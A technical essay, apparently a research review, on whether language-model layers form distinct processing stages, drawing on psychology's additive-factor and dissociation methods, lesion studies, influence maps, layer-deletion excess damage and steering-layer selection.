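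- **Compensation in the middle.** Suppose layers 9 to 13 each add 2 to the right answer's logit, but later layers make up 80 percent of the loss when layer 11 is missing. The deletion curve reads 2, 2, 0.4, 2, 2. Holding the later components at their normal outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, should fill in the dip.

The method can also create a peak, as restoring ten layers at once did in Guo and colleagues' diffusion model.

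Two processing steps can use the same mechanism, but people tend to assume that they need different ones, which makes a repeated operation easy to overlook. Sternberg (2001), *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, gives the example of a reader who makes a first guess at a badly printed word, then runs the same recognition process again with the guess as a guide. A flow chart would show two steps, though the same hardware might carry out both.

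### Separate modifiability

By Sternberg's criterion, two parts of a process are separate if an experimenter can change each without changing the other. The simplest case has two experimental factors, F and G, and two measures, A and B. The evidence consists of four results: F changes A, F does not change B, G changes B, and G does not change A.

Sternberg illustrates this with a 1981 experiment by Seth Roberts. Rats learned to press a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, their pressing sped up until about when food was due and then slowed down. Roberts varied the delay before the food and, separately, the share of trials with food.

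| Change | Effect on when pressing peaks | Effect on how fast the rats press at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| **Food due after 40 seconds instead of 20** | 20 ± 1 seconds later | −1.3 ± 2.5 presses per minute |
| **Food on 80% of trials instead of 20%** | 1.1 ± 1.0 seconds later | +42 ± 5 presses per minute |

The delay changed the timing of the rats' presses but hardly affected their rate, while the share of trials with food changed the rate but hardly affected the timing. The rats therefore seem to have a timing process separate from whatever sets their rate of pressing.

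All four results are necessary. If Roberts had varied only the delay, the rate might have stayed the same because nothing could change it. The second factor changed the rate a lot, which rules this out. The two null results also need precise data, because enough noise would hide any effect.

A researcher could test a curve with two peaks in the same way. For the question "Which month comes three months after February?", making the sum harder might change only the first peak, and asking for the answer in French might change only the second. That would be good evidence that the network performs two different operations. If every change affected both peaks equally, it would be more likely that the network performs one operation twice.

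When layers work in sequence, a change to the earlier operation also changes the input to the later one. Sternberg still counts the two operations as separate if a suitable measure of the later one reflects how it works and not just its input. The height of a peak may not be such a measure. If the harder sum makes an earlier layer write a weaker signal, the later peak could shrink even though the later layer works as before.

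### Additive effects and what they support

Psychologists often have only one measure, usually the time a person takes to respond. Sternberg's additive-factor method is designed for this case. If a task consists of two successive stages, A and B, and factor F affects only the first while G affects only the second, the response time is

RT = T_A(F) + T_B(G)

and the effects of the two factors add.

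*The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses an example in which people name the colour of a printed word. They are slower when the colour is faint, and slower when the word names a different colour. Suppose a faint colour adds 60 milliseconds and a conflicting word adds 100. If the two affect separate, successive stages, both together should add 160 milliseconds. The two effects did add in this way in data from Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney.

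Stafford and Gurney nevertheless rejected the inference to two stages, because they thought a model with a single process could produce the same pattern. An older objection comes from cascade models, in which a later process starts on partial results before the earlier one has finished. Such a model therefore has no successive stages, but it can still produce almost exactly additive effects on average response time.

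Sternberg replies that additivity makes stages more probable but does not prove them. If stages would produce additive effects 90 percent of the time and rival models 30 percent of the time, finding additivity would triple the odds in favour of stages. Other data can then help choose between the remaining models. Roberts and Sternberg, for example, used the spread of response times as well as the average.

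He also argues that cascade models weaken the case for successive stages but not for separate processes, because their additivity comes from distinct processes that different factors influence. He thinks the single-process model would be a more serious challenge, but its effects weren't additive. Across five strengths of colour, the simulated delay from a conflicting word ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 units, whereas additive effects would have kept it constant.

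The method doesn't transfer directly to layers. A layer takes about the same time on an easy prompt as on a hard one, so a researcher would have to measure something like a logit instead of response time. Because logits are close to a sum of the layers' outputs, additive effects on a logit are evidence that layers contribute separately, but they are little evidence of whether one stage follows another.

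### Why two measures are better than one

Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, is more sceptical about additivity than Sternberg. A single process might combine two factors, F and G, into one quantity, E = uF + vG, and if the measure is proportional to E, the factors' effects will add. A more complicated single process could produce almost any pattern on one measure, including lines that cross.

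With two measures, some patterns rule out a single process. Henson assumes only that each measure is monotonic, meaning that as the output of the process increases, the measure either never falls or never rises. The measures don't have to be linear or on the same scale.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposite trends:** measure A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Opposite trends:** measure B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
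| **Reversed association:** measure A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Reversed association:** measure B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The opposite trends cross, but one process can explain them if its output raises measure A and lowers measure B. In the reversed association, both measures rise from condition 1 to condition 2, then A rises and B falls from condition 2 to condition 3. From lowest to highest, the conditions are in the order 1, 2, 3 on A and 1, 3, 2 on B. A single quantity can't follow both orders, so at least two things must be changing.

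For layer curves, the conditions are depths and the measures are the effects of two interventions. Two curves that merely cross may therefore reflect one quantity that changes with depth. A reversed association is stronger evidence for more than one quantity, but it doesn't show that the layers form two groups.

The hypothetical network of 32 identical layers is a counterexample. Each layer moves some of coordinate a into coordinate b and loses 3 percent of b, and the output depends on b. The table compares disturbing a by 1.5 with disturbing b by 1.

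| Disturbance added before | Layer 2 | Layer 19 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of adding 1.5 to a** | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| **Effect of adding 1 to b** | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The curves cross between layers 22 and 23, about 70 percent of the way through the network. They also form a reversed association, since both rise up to layer 19 and then one falls while the other keeps rising. Henson's inference is correct here, because the network does two things. It moves a into b, and it loses some of b. But every layer does both, and nothing changes at layer 22. The crossing point also depends on the sizes of the disturbances. If the researcher added 1 to a instead of 1.5, the curves would never cross.

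Henson gives a similar warning about brains. When two connected regions respond differently, the difference may come from regions that feed into them. In a layer sweep, the difference may come from later layers instead, because the researcher disturbs one layer and measures the output. A difference between two curves at layer 10 can arise in layer 10 or in any layer after it.

### Two interventions on calendar arithmetic

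The two crossing steps that Haim and McNamee found are much sharper than the ones in this network. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some calendar math. Three months from February is", with twelve intervals and twelve starting months, making 144 prompts. They also used 49 prompts about days of the week and 144 about hours on a clock. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 59 to 95 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and task.

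Haim and McNamee made two kinds of steering vector at each layer, both by subtracting average states. An input vector is the difference between two starting months, and they added it at the month's own token. An output vector is the difference between last-token states when the model predicts one month and when it predicts another, and they added it at the last token. In both cases they measured

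effect = change in (logit of the new answer − logit of the old answer).

Input vectors worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output vectors worked in the last third. Vectors for the interval, such as the difference between "three" and "four", also worked only in the earlier layers. The estimated crossing points for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5 percent of the model's depth. Haim and McNamee conclude that the models switch sharply from processing the context to forming a prediction.

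#### A rival explanation

The two kinds of vector differ in content and go to different tokens, so the crossing may show when information moves from one token to another. In the eight-layer example about the Colosseum, a single attention step produced a falling curve at the landmark and a rising curve at the last token. Likewise, once the necessary information has moved from "February" to the last token, changing "February" no longer matters, whatever kind of processing comes next. An increase in the share of information that has moved could, by itself, lower one curve and raise the other.

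Like patching curves, these curves have fixed ends, so they had to cross somewhere, and only the depth and sharpness of the crossing are informative. One end is fixed because the last token is "is" in every prompt, so an output vector made from its embedding would be zero. The other is fixed because a very late change to the month's token can't reach the last token.

Some of Haim and McNamee's other evidence is less open to this objection. They compared states at the fourth token from the end of Wikipedia passages. In early layers, the angle between two states was unrelated to how much the model's predictions differed, but in later layers, states that pointed in similar directions tended to have similar predictions. Because the position is fixed, this is evidence that the way the model organizes its states changes across layers. But the change was more gradual than the crossing, and it could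 still depend partly on information arriving from other tokens.

Haim and McNamee also changed the direction of a state while keeping its length. This worked at the last token in later layers but did almost nothing at the input tokens at any depth. The failure at the input tokens is surprising because a layer's normalization step discards length anyway, so giving "January" the average direction of "February" should nearly amount to swapping the months. They point out that the direction of the final state determines which token ranks highest, which explains the success at the last token but not the failure at the input tokens.

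#### The control that would decide

Haim and McNamee never varied the kind of vector and the position independently. A better test would make both vectors from last-token states, grouping the prompts once by starting month and once by predicted month, and add both at the last token. The 144 prompts suit this test because each starting month occurs once with each correct answer, so the average for a starting month doesn't favour any answer. Both vectors would need to be the same length relative to the stream.

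If the starting-month vector works at the last token in some layers, and only the predicted-month vector works there in later layers, the processing at that token changes from input to answer. If only the predicted-month vector ever works there, starting at the layer where the information arrives, the original crossing probably marks that arrival.

A second test would add a predicted-month vector at the starting month's token. The interval comes earlier in the prompt, so the model has enough information at that token to compute "May". If adding the vector there changes the answer, the prediction forms before the information moves.

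Both tests would need to compare single layers, because any stretch of layers in which the last token holds the inputs but not the answer may be short. On similar questions in Llama, *Arithmetic in the Wild* found the result at the last token only about three layers after the number of steps arrived there. For now, Haim and McNamee's crossing is good evidence of when the input tokens stop mattering, but weak evidence that the kind of processing changes sharply.

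### Language symptoms by depth

Measuring two kinds of error under one intervention also gives two curves, and it avoids the problem of different positions. Neuropsychologists do this when they look for a double dissociation, where damage to one brain region impairs one task but not another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

The pattern has the same form as Sternberg's four results, but he thinks it shows less. It indicates that each region is necessary for its own task, but doesn't show how the process behind either task divides into parts. He also cites a dispute over whether damaging an artificial network with no modules can produce double dissociations. Some researchers say it can, and others say this happens only in small networks.

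In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, each with about a billion parameters, for symptoms of aphasia. They damaged one weight matrix at a time, from the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in each layer, by setting 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its weights to zero. Each damaged model then answered 20 prompts from an aphasia test, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored answers.

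To compare depths, Roll and colleagues used the lesions that removed at least 75 percent of the weights. They rescaled each symptom's curve to run from 0 at its lowest point to 1 at its highest. Curves tended to be more similar for symptoms in the same category (average correlation 0.52) than for symptoms in different categories (0.23). The table also gives each category's average rate per symptom in answers to prompts that ask for a passage of text.

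| Category | Example | Where lesions cause it most | Rate in damaged models | Rate in intact models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Syntactic** | Missing function words | Earliest layers | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| **Semantic** | Unclear meaning | First half, for several symptoms | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| **Fluency** | False starts | Around 60% of depth | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| **Phonological** | Sound-based word errors | Around 60% of depth | 0.1% | 0.0% |

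The rescaling hides how rare some of these symptoms are. A symptom that rises from 0 to 0.2 percent gets the same curve as one that rises from 0 to 50 percent. The rates in the table are averages over all layers and amounts of damage, so the rates at particular depths could be higher. Even so, a rate of 0.1 percent is one case in a thousand answers, too few to show that early lesions don't affect phonology.

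Roll and colleagues report no results that establish a double dissociation between two symptoms, and they describe their depth results as exploratory. The most promising pair is probably a syntactic symptom, such as missing function words, and a fluency symptom, such as false starts. A double dissociation would require an early lesion to increase the syntactic symptom but not the fluency symptom, and a lesion at 60 percent of depth to do the reverse. Both comparisons should use actual rates, with the intact model as the baseline.

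#### Amount of damage as a single cause

Even that result might reflect only how badly each lesion damages the model. Lesions in early layers generally do more harm. When one MLP matrix in Gemma's first layer was removed, the model wrote "the" over and over, which the scorer counted as short and simplified utterances, a syntactic symptom. A model can make false starts only if it can still begin a sentence, so false starts could be most common at moderate damage and disappear at severe damage. Their peak would then fall later in the network even if no layer specialized in fluency.

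Henson's method wouldn't detect this, because a symptom that rises and then falls with the amount of damage isn't a monotonic measure. A better check is to compare lesions that do equal damage at different depths. If a mild early lesion causes the same symptoms as a severe lesion at 60 percent of depth, the curves differ mostly because of the severity of the damage.

Roll and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their main finding, that attention and MLP lesions cause different symptoms. They matched 96 pairs of lesions in the same layers by how much each changed the next-token predictions and the final state. The symptom profiles still differed by a median distance of 27 percentage points. Their evidence that the two parts of a layer differ is therefore better than their evidence that depths differ.

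#### Curves that never cross

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* compared a damaged model's picture naming with that of stroke patients and found two groups of curves that stay apart. At all 40 layers, the model resembled patients more on semantic and word-finding errors than on phonological errors, where the similarity remained near zero. At layer 22, the confidence intervals of the two groups were 0.09 apart. The paper presents this separation as its strongest evidence for a dissociation in the model's architecture.

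The separation is reliable, but it is only half of a double dissociation. No lesion made the model resemble patients on phonological errors, so there is no evidence that this measure could have risen at any layer. The result therefore fits the paper's own explanation that the model doesn't process the sounds of words, and is not evidence that two functions are in different layers.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that lesions guided by a classifier isolated separate circuits for different language functions, including grammatical fluency. But a circuit can include parts of many layers, so separate circuits need not form separate stages.

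#### Little effect after 70 percent of depth

In the models Roll and colleagues tested, lesions beyond about 70 percent of the network's depth had almost no effect on any symptom. They suggest that the most essential processing happens early and that the later layers refine the output. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from single-layer deletions in GPT-2, which showed that early layers were critical for establishing the predictions.

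The flat stretch may also be partly due to effects the test can't detect. Roll and colleagues had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so a lesion that changed the probabilities but not the top-ranked token would leave the text the same. Lad and colleagues, who used KL divergence, found sensitive layers near the end of some models.

The absence of symptoms can be misleading. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model, removing a component from any one of the layers tested produced no detectable symptoms. But when Roll and colleagues zeroed only a quarter of the weights in the same kind of MLP matrix in several layers at once, the model repeated itself in 41 percent of its answers.

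## Measuring how strongly layers depend on one another

A stage is defined by how strongly layers depend on each other, but a layer-sensitivity curve doesn't measure this dependence. Researchers can measure it in two ways.

One is to skip layer i and record how much each later layer's contribution changes. If u(j) is the vector that layer j normally adds to the residual stream, and u′(j) is the vector it adds when layer i is missing, then

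influence of i on j = ‖u(j) − u′(j)‖ / ‖u(j)‖.

Suppose layer 20 normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when layer 8 is missing. The difference has length 3, so the influence of layer 8 on layer 20 is 3/5 = 0.6. A grid of these values for all pairs of layers is an influence map.

The other is to delete two layers together. If E(i) is the damage from deleting layer i alone and E(i,j) the damage from deleting both, then

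excess damage = E(i,j) − E(i) − E(j).

The excess is positive if the layers can compensate for each other, negative if one affects the output only through the other, and zero if they contribute independently.

The two measurements can give different results. In the OR-gate example, where layers 3 and 5 each supply enough information for the right answer, skipping layer 3 doesn't change what layer 5 adds, so the influence is zero. But the model loses the answer only when both layers are skipped, so the excess is large. Influence is closer to the links in Simon's account of near-decomposability, while excess shows which links matter for the output. Excess also takes more computation to measure. For an 80-layer model, a full influence map takes 80 runs per prompt, because each run measures one layer's influence on all later layers. A full map of excess damage takes 80 runs with one layer skipped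 and 3,160 with two.

### Two networks with the same curve

In two hypothetical six-layer networks, deleting any one layer raises the loss by 1. In the first network, the excess is 0.4 for two layers in the same group (layers 1–3 or layers 4–6) and 0.05 for two layers in different groups. In the second, it is 0.19 for every pair.

| | Two groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Deleting any one layer** | 1 | 1 |
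| **Sum of one layer's five excesses** | 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.95 | 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 |
| **Deleting layers 1 and 2** | 2.4 | 2.19 |
| **Deleting layers 1 and 4** | 2.05 | 2.19 |

Both single-layer curves are flat, and a curve of each layer's total excess would be flat too. Only the individual pairs show that the first network is nearly decomposable, with links eight times as strong within groups as between them.

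A third network shows how a researcher could find groups that aren't there. Suppose the excess depends only on distance, falling from 0.4 for neighbouring layers to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 as the layers get further apart. The average excess is 0.33 within layers 1–3 and within layers 4–6, and 0.14 between the two groups. Layers close together have stronger links wherever the network is split, so this difference isn't evidence of a boundary after layer 3.

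Comparing pairs of layers that are equally far apart solves this problem. In the third network, layers 3 and 4 have the same excess as layers 2 and 3, although only layers 3 and 4 are on opposite sides of the supposed boundary. In the network with two groups, the excess is 0.05 for layers 3 and 4 and 0.4 for layers 2 and 3.

### Excess damage in language models

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made the largest set of such measurements in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, to find out which layers engineers can remove to make a model faster. They divided the layers of four models into pairs and deleted every combination of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model.

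In each model, three to five groups, usually the first ones, each more than doubled perplexity when removed alone. Pairs of these groups had a large negative excess because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. This floor effect isn't evidence that one group acts through the other.

For the other groups, the excess was positive and shrank with distance. In the fitted curves, it fell to 37 percent of its value every 2.9 layers in Gemma 3 4B and every 6.4 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. These models therefore look more like the third network than the first. But Su and colleagues averaged over all pairs at each distance, which would hide any boundary.

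They also tested several explanations for the excess. Self-repair explained little of it. The share of a removed contribution that later layers restored had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the excess, compared with 0.72 for the distance between layers. The excess persisted when they replaced the removed layers with their average contributions, so it doesn't come only from the unusual states that deletion creates. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring layers do similar work. At a given distance, layers with more similar updates had a larger excess in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, but not in Gemma.

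Positive and negative excesses can both occur within a few layers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the excess for the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small on a task comparing years. Deleting MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, deleting MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and deleting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. MLP 2 also had a positive excess with MLP 3. The other four pairs had a negative excess, as one would expect if the later MLP used the earlier one's output. Averaging over such a group could make strong links cancel out, so a test for stages should use the absolute value of the excess.

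Pairwise terms don't capture all of the dependence either. In Su and colleagues' models, they explained between 52 and 76 percent of the departure from additivity when three groups were removed. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed eleven attention heads in GPT-2 small that retrieve a name or back up the ones that do. Removing them one at a time caused losses that summed to 0.67, but removing them together caused a loss of 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the separate losses summed to roughly the joint loss, so the excess isn't just from removing many heads at once.

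### Influence maps of language models

Csordás and colleagues made influence maps of Llama 3.1 70B from ten school mathematics problems. For each pair of layers, they took the largest value over all tokens and problems, because the model might use some links only rarely. A low value is therefore good evidence that a link is weak on those problems, but a high value may come from a single token.

Even by this measure, layers in the second half had little influence on each other. In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the changes only at later tokens. Apart from a few at the very top, second-half layers then had almost no influence. The model evidently reuses little of what these layers compute when it processes later tokens.

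The layers in the second half depend more on the first half than on each other, which is evidence against treating the second half as a stage. If each row of the map shows the influence of one skipped layer, the rows are mostly bright for layers in the first half and dim for layers in the second. Stages, as groups of layers that depend mostly on their own members, would instead appear as bright squares along the diagonal. The map does support a change in how the layers work about halfway up. Averaging each row would turn the map into a single-layer curve and keep most of the bright-to-dim pattern.

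One layer can also influence another through the layers between them, which would blur any blocks. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured direct links by subtracting one layer's contribution from a single later layer's input. The strong direct links were sparse and some joined layers far apart, so they could form a mechanism without forming a stage.

#### Harder problems and deeper layers

If a model solves a problem in steps, a later step needs the result of an earlier one, so harder problems should rely on deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They also erased the state at one token and layer at a time. In a simple arithmetic problem, erasing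 a number's state stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth for every number, including those used in later steps.

They conclude that the models don't compose intermediate results over depth. The evidence against a shift large enough to move the average is good, but a few extra steps within the first half might not show up. They tested 20 examples at each level of difficulty. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows it.

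The maps of Llama 3.1 8B and 405B resembled the one for 70B. In the Qwen 3 models the contrast between the halves was weaker, and Qwen 3 32B had a different pattern. Its early layers hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens. From around layer 40 the model began to combine those results, and one layer drew on many of the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the model combines information at a particular place, but it gives little support to the idea that the layers before it form a stage, since they seem to work separately.

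### Low-effect regions in protein models

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, made the same kind of map for 26 protein models from seven families. These models predict amino acids instead of words, and many fill in masked positions, so they have no "later" tokens. For the masked models, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the largest effect on masked positions where they had not intervened. They used 40 proteins and set each influence map beside a map of CKA similarity between layers.

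Skipping late layers usually had little effect, and in most families the contrast with earlier layers grew with model size. All the models that don't work from left to right also had a second region, near the start, where skipping layers had little effect. The similarity maps showed high values in the same regions. Siji and colleagues suggest that depth may be organized into stages with weaker dependencies across certain ranges of layers, as in the account of Lad and colleagues.

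A low-effect region could mark a gap between stages, but it could also contain layers that do little or that matter only at the same position. The maps measure effects on other positions, so they can't rule out strong links between layers at the same position. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers may refine features whose effects on other positions appear only later.

The similarity maps add less support than they seem to, at least for late layers. As with effective depth, high similarity among late layers is normal in a residual network, even when every layer adds something new. Regions of high similarity among early layers are more informative, because accumulation alone would make neighbouring early layers less similar than neighbouring late ones.

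ESM3, one of the exceptions, provides the best case for a boundary. The model can read a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or both, and the weakest effects were mainly in its early layers. Its predictions about mutations barely improved over the first 60 percent of the layers, then improved quickly. At about the same depth, its states for a sequence and for the corresponding structure stopped resembling each other. Siji and colleagues propose that the early layers align the two kinds of input. The change at 60 percent is fairly convincing because three different measurements agree, but none of them shows that the early layers depend mostly on each other.

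ProGen3 was a different kind of exception. Its contrast between early and late layers didn't grow with model size, perhaps because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Processing the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* separates these phases in Qwen3-8B. One map shows the effect of skipping a layer in both phases, and another shows the effect of skipping it only while the model reads the prompt. If skipping a layer only during the prompt still changes later layers while the model writes, that layer must normally store something in the prompt's states that the model uses afterwards.

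Two further maps show direct links, one for all positions and one for generated tokens only. In all four maps, skipping or subtracting middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The study concludes that abstract reasoning takes place in a middle stage.

The maps are better evidence that the middle layers are important than that they form a stage. A stage would need weaker links across its edges than within it, but the argument relies on how strongly the middle layers affect later layers in general, which is again a pattern in the maps' rows.

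The study also scored attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or preserve it, and repeated this in four other models. The combining heads were concentrated in the early to middle layers of Qwen3-4B and across a broader range in Qwen3-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B they alternated with preserving heads across the middle layers, and in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model the pattern was noisy. The study counts all four as the same organization because the combining heads lie away from the outermost layers. That criterion is too loose to test for a stage, since most of a network lies away from its outermost layers. The alternation in Llama is closer to evidence against a contiguous stage.

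### Models with known blocks

If ordinary models show no clear blocks, the maps might be unable to reveal them. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) provide a check in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, because they trained models whose possible block boundaries were known in advance. They started with four layers and repeatedly inserted a copied block of four layers in the middle, training further each time, until the models had 24 layers.

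The influence maps of these models had a pattern that repeated every four layers. Skipping the second layer of a middle block usually disturbed the third layer most, and the third layer depended directly on almost all earlier layers. An ordinary model with the same architecture didn't show this pattern.

Other interventions also gave evidence for the boundaries. Swapping whole blocks of four layers did much less harm in the grown models than in the ordinary one. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers was especially harmful when the group started at layer 6, 10 or 14 and so straddled a boundary.

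Influence maps can therefore reveal blocks, at least when training encourages them. This also fits Simon's argument about watchmakers, because a grown model has to work at each shorter depth before it gets more layers. But even these blocks aren't nearly decomposable, since the third layer of each block depends on almost all the layers before it. They are better described as repeated units that share a pattern of roles.

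### Testing for a boundary

Reading a map by eye makes it easy to mistake a gradual change for an edge. A better test compares two models of the measured links. In the simplest smooth model, the size of the excess depends only on distance:

excess(i,j) = a · exp(−|i − j| / λ),

where a sets the overall strength and λ is the number of layers over which it falls to 37 percent. A breakpoint model multiplies this by a factor r whenever i and j lie on opposite sides of a boundary b. If r is 1 there is no boundary, and if r is near 0 the two sides are almost separate.

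The breakpoint model will always fit the original data at least as well as the smooth model, because it has two more adjustable numbers. A researcher should therefore fit both models, including the choice of b, on some of the prompts and compare their errors on the rest. The smooth model should also allow links to strengthen or weaken gradually with depth. Otherwise the breakpoint model could have lower error only because its step approximates a gradual change.

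Bootstrapping then shows how precisely the data determine the boundary b. The researcher repeatedly resamples the prompts with replacement and estimates b each time. If the estimates are spread across half the network, the data don't determine a boundary.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) combined three measures of change between neighbouring layers in eight Llama and Qwen models. They found two peaks in every model and took them as boundaries between three segments. They then bootstrapped the boundaries to get 95 percent intervals, which were 17 to 60 layers wide in seven of the eight models. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, they placed the boundaries at layers 28 and 55, with intervals 59 and 60 layers wide. Only Qwen1.5-14B had narrow intervals, which were 0 and 2 layers wide.

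Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions. That explanation may be right, but it undermines their conclusion that every model has discrete boundaries. The measures also compare only neighbouring layers, so even narrow intervals wouldn't establish that the segments are stages.

A boundary can also have a stable location without marking a qualitative shift. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by a model, identifies a "transition zone" that begins at layer 23. The starting layer varied by only about 0.1 across 1,000 bootstrap samples, which the study treats as strong evidence of a qualitative shift. But the point where a steadily rising straight line crosses a threshold will also be stable given enough data. Bootstrapping measures how precisely a boundary has been estimated, while testing whether the boundary exists requires a comparison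 with a smooth model.

It also helps to know how often a method finds boundaries in data that have none. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured this for abrupt changes between the steps of a model's written reasoning by applying its tests to flat simulated series. On real data, testing every step separately without correcting for the number of tests flagged 3 to 10 times as many steps as the study's own method. Searching through the 31 possible boundaries in a 32-layer model also risks finding false ones. For layers, the simulated data should include slopes and humps as well as flat series, because identical layers can produce those shapes.

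Two further controls test what causes a boundary. If the same blocks appear when a random vector of the same length replaces a layer's contribution, they don't reflect what the layer computes. If they appear in an untrained network with the same architecture, they must come from the architecture or the measurement.

None of the studies of influence maps or excess damage compares a breakpoint model with a smooth one on held-out prompts. Su and colleagues could make this comparison without running their models again, since they stored the loss for every combination of deleted groups on every text. They used only 16 texts to choose layers and 16 to test them, so the comparison would detect only a fairly sharp boundary. The grown models would be a good first test because their boundaries are known. If the comparison missed those, we could conclude little from its results on an ordinary model.

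## Choosing a layer to intervene on

A layer-sensitivity curve can help a researcher predict where an intervention will work without explaining what the network does there. If steering at layer 13 changes a model's answers more than steering at any other layer, that is a good reason to use layer 13 on similar prompts, whether the peak comes from a processing stage or from the way later layers transmit the disturbance. Conversely, an attempt to explain what a layer does may not show where to intervene. Causal tracing, for example, aims to find where a model recalls a fact, but it hardly helps researchers choose which layer to edit.

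### Where steering works best

*How Far Can You Steer?* found that steering gains on one set of questions closely predicted the gains on another. The study steered four models on seven behaviours, using questions with two possible answers, and measured how far the probability moved towards the intended answer. It chose layers and steering strengths on the first set and tested them on the second. Over 109 settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. In each model, the steering vector beat nearly all random vectors of the same length in at least 90 percent of the settings, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

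| Model | Layers in model | Best layers | Relative depth | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 13 (5 of 7 behaviours) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | 13 (4 of 7) |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | 13 (6 of 7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | 18 (5 of 7) |

The choice of layer 13 for refusal in Llama 2 7B agrees with the results of Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024). In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, they tested steering at every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models and found that steering refusal worked best about 40% of the way through the layers.

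### What a moving peak shows

The difference between models doesn't favour either view of depth. Qwen2.5 may reach the relevant stage later if networks have stages, or it may take more layers to build up the same information if computation is spread out.

The Llama 2 results show that the larger model isn't just a longer stack of the same layers, but they don't establish that the hump marks a processing stage. In the hypothetical network of identical layers, the hump always lies 14 layers before the readout. In Llama 2, a peak at 0.4 of the depth leaves about 19 layers after it in the 7B model and 48 in the 70B model. However, if a deeper model does the same work in finer steps, as Csordás and colleagues found for two Qwen models, its hump would stay at the same fraction of the depth even without a stage.

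The agreement between behaviours within a model is also hard to interpret. In all seven tests the model chooses between two answers, so the shared peak may have more to do with how it makes that choice than with refusal or sycophancy.

In open-ended writing, the best layer depends on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. Steering worked over a wide range of layers and strengths for some concepts, but only over a narrow range for others.

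Robertson and colleagues trace part of this difference to the steering vector, which is an average over many questions. For some concepts, the direction changes from one question to the next. They measure this with a ratio called granularity, which is the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same question divided by the average over all pairs of vectors. Averages of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, give a granularity of 2. Concepts with higher granularity tended to take longer to tune and to reach lower scores (a correlation of −0.46 with the best score found). A narrow steering peak may therefore mean that a single vector suits the concept poorly, rather than that the model handles the concept in only a few layers.

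### Choosing a layer without trying them all

Testing every layer is slow, especially when steering at several layers at once, because there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. Several methods instead score each layer using the states already recorded to make the steering vector. These states come in pairs, one with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average difference between them.

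*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ranks layers by the sum of two scores, discriminability and consistency. Discriminability is the share of the variation along the steering direction that comes from the gap between the two groups of states. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's difference.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) treats each pair's difference as a point and finds the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. A layer's score is the total length of these lines, so a layer scores high if the differences vary a lot from pair to pair.

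The two methods can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a researcher has three pairs of states at each of two layers. The states vary along a single line, and the state without the behaviour in each pair is 0.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| **States with the behaviour** | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 9 |
| **Steering vector** | 5 | 5 |
| **Discriminability** | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| **Consistency** | 1 | 1 |
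| **Length of connecting lines** | 2 | 8 |

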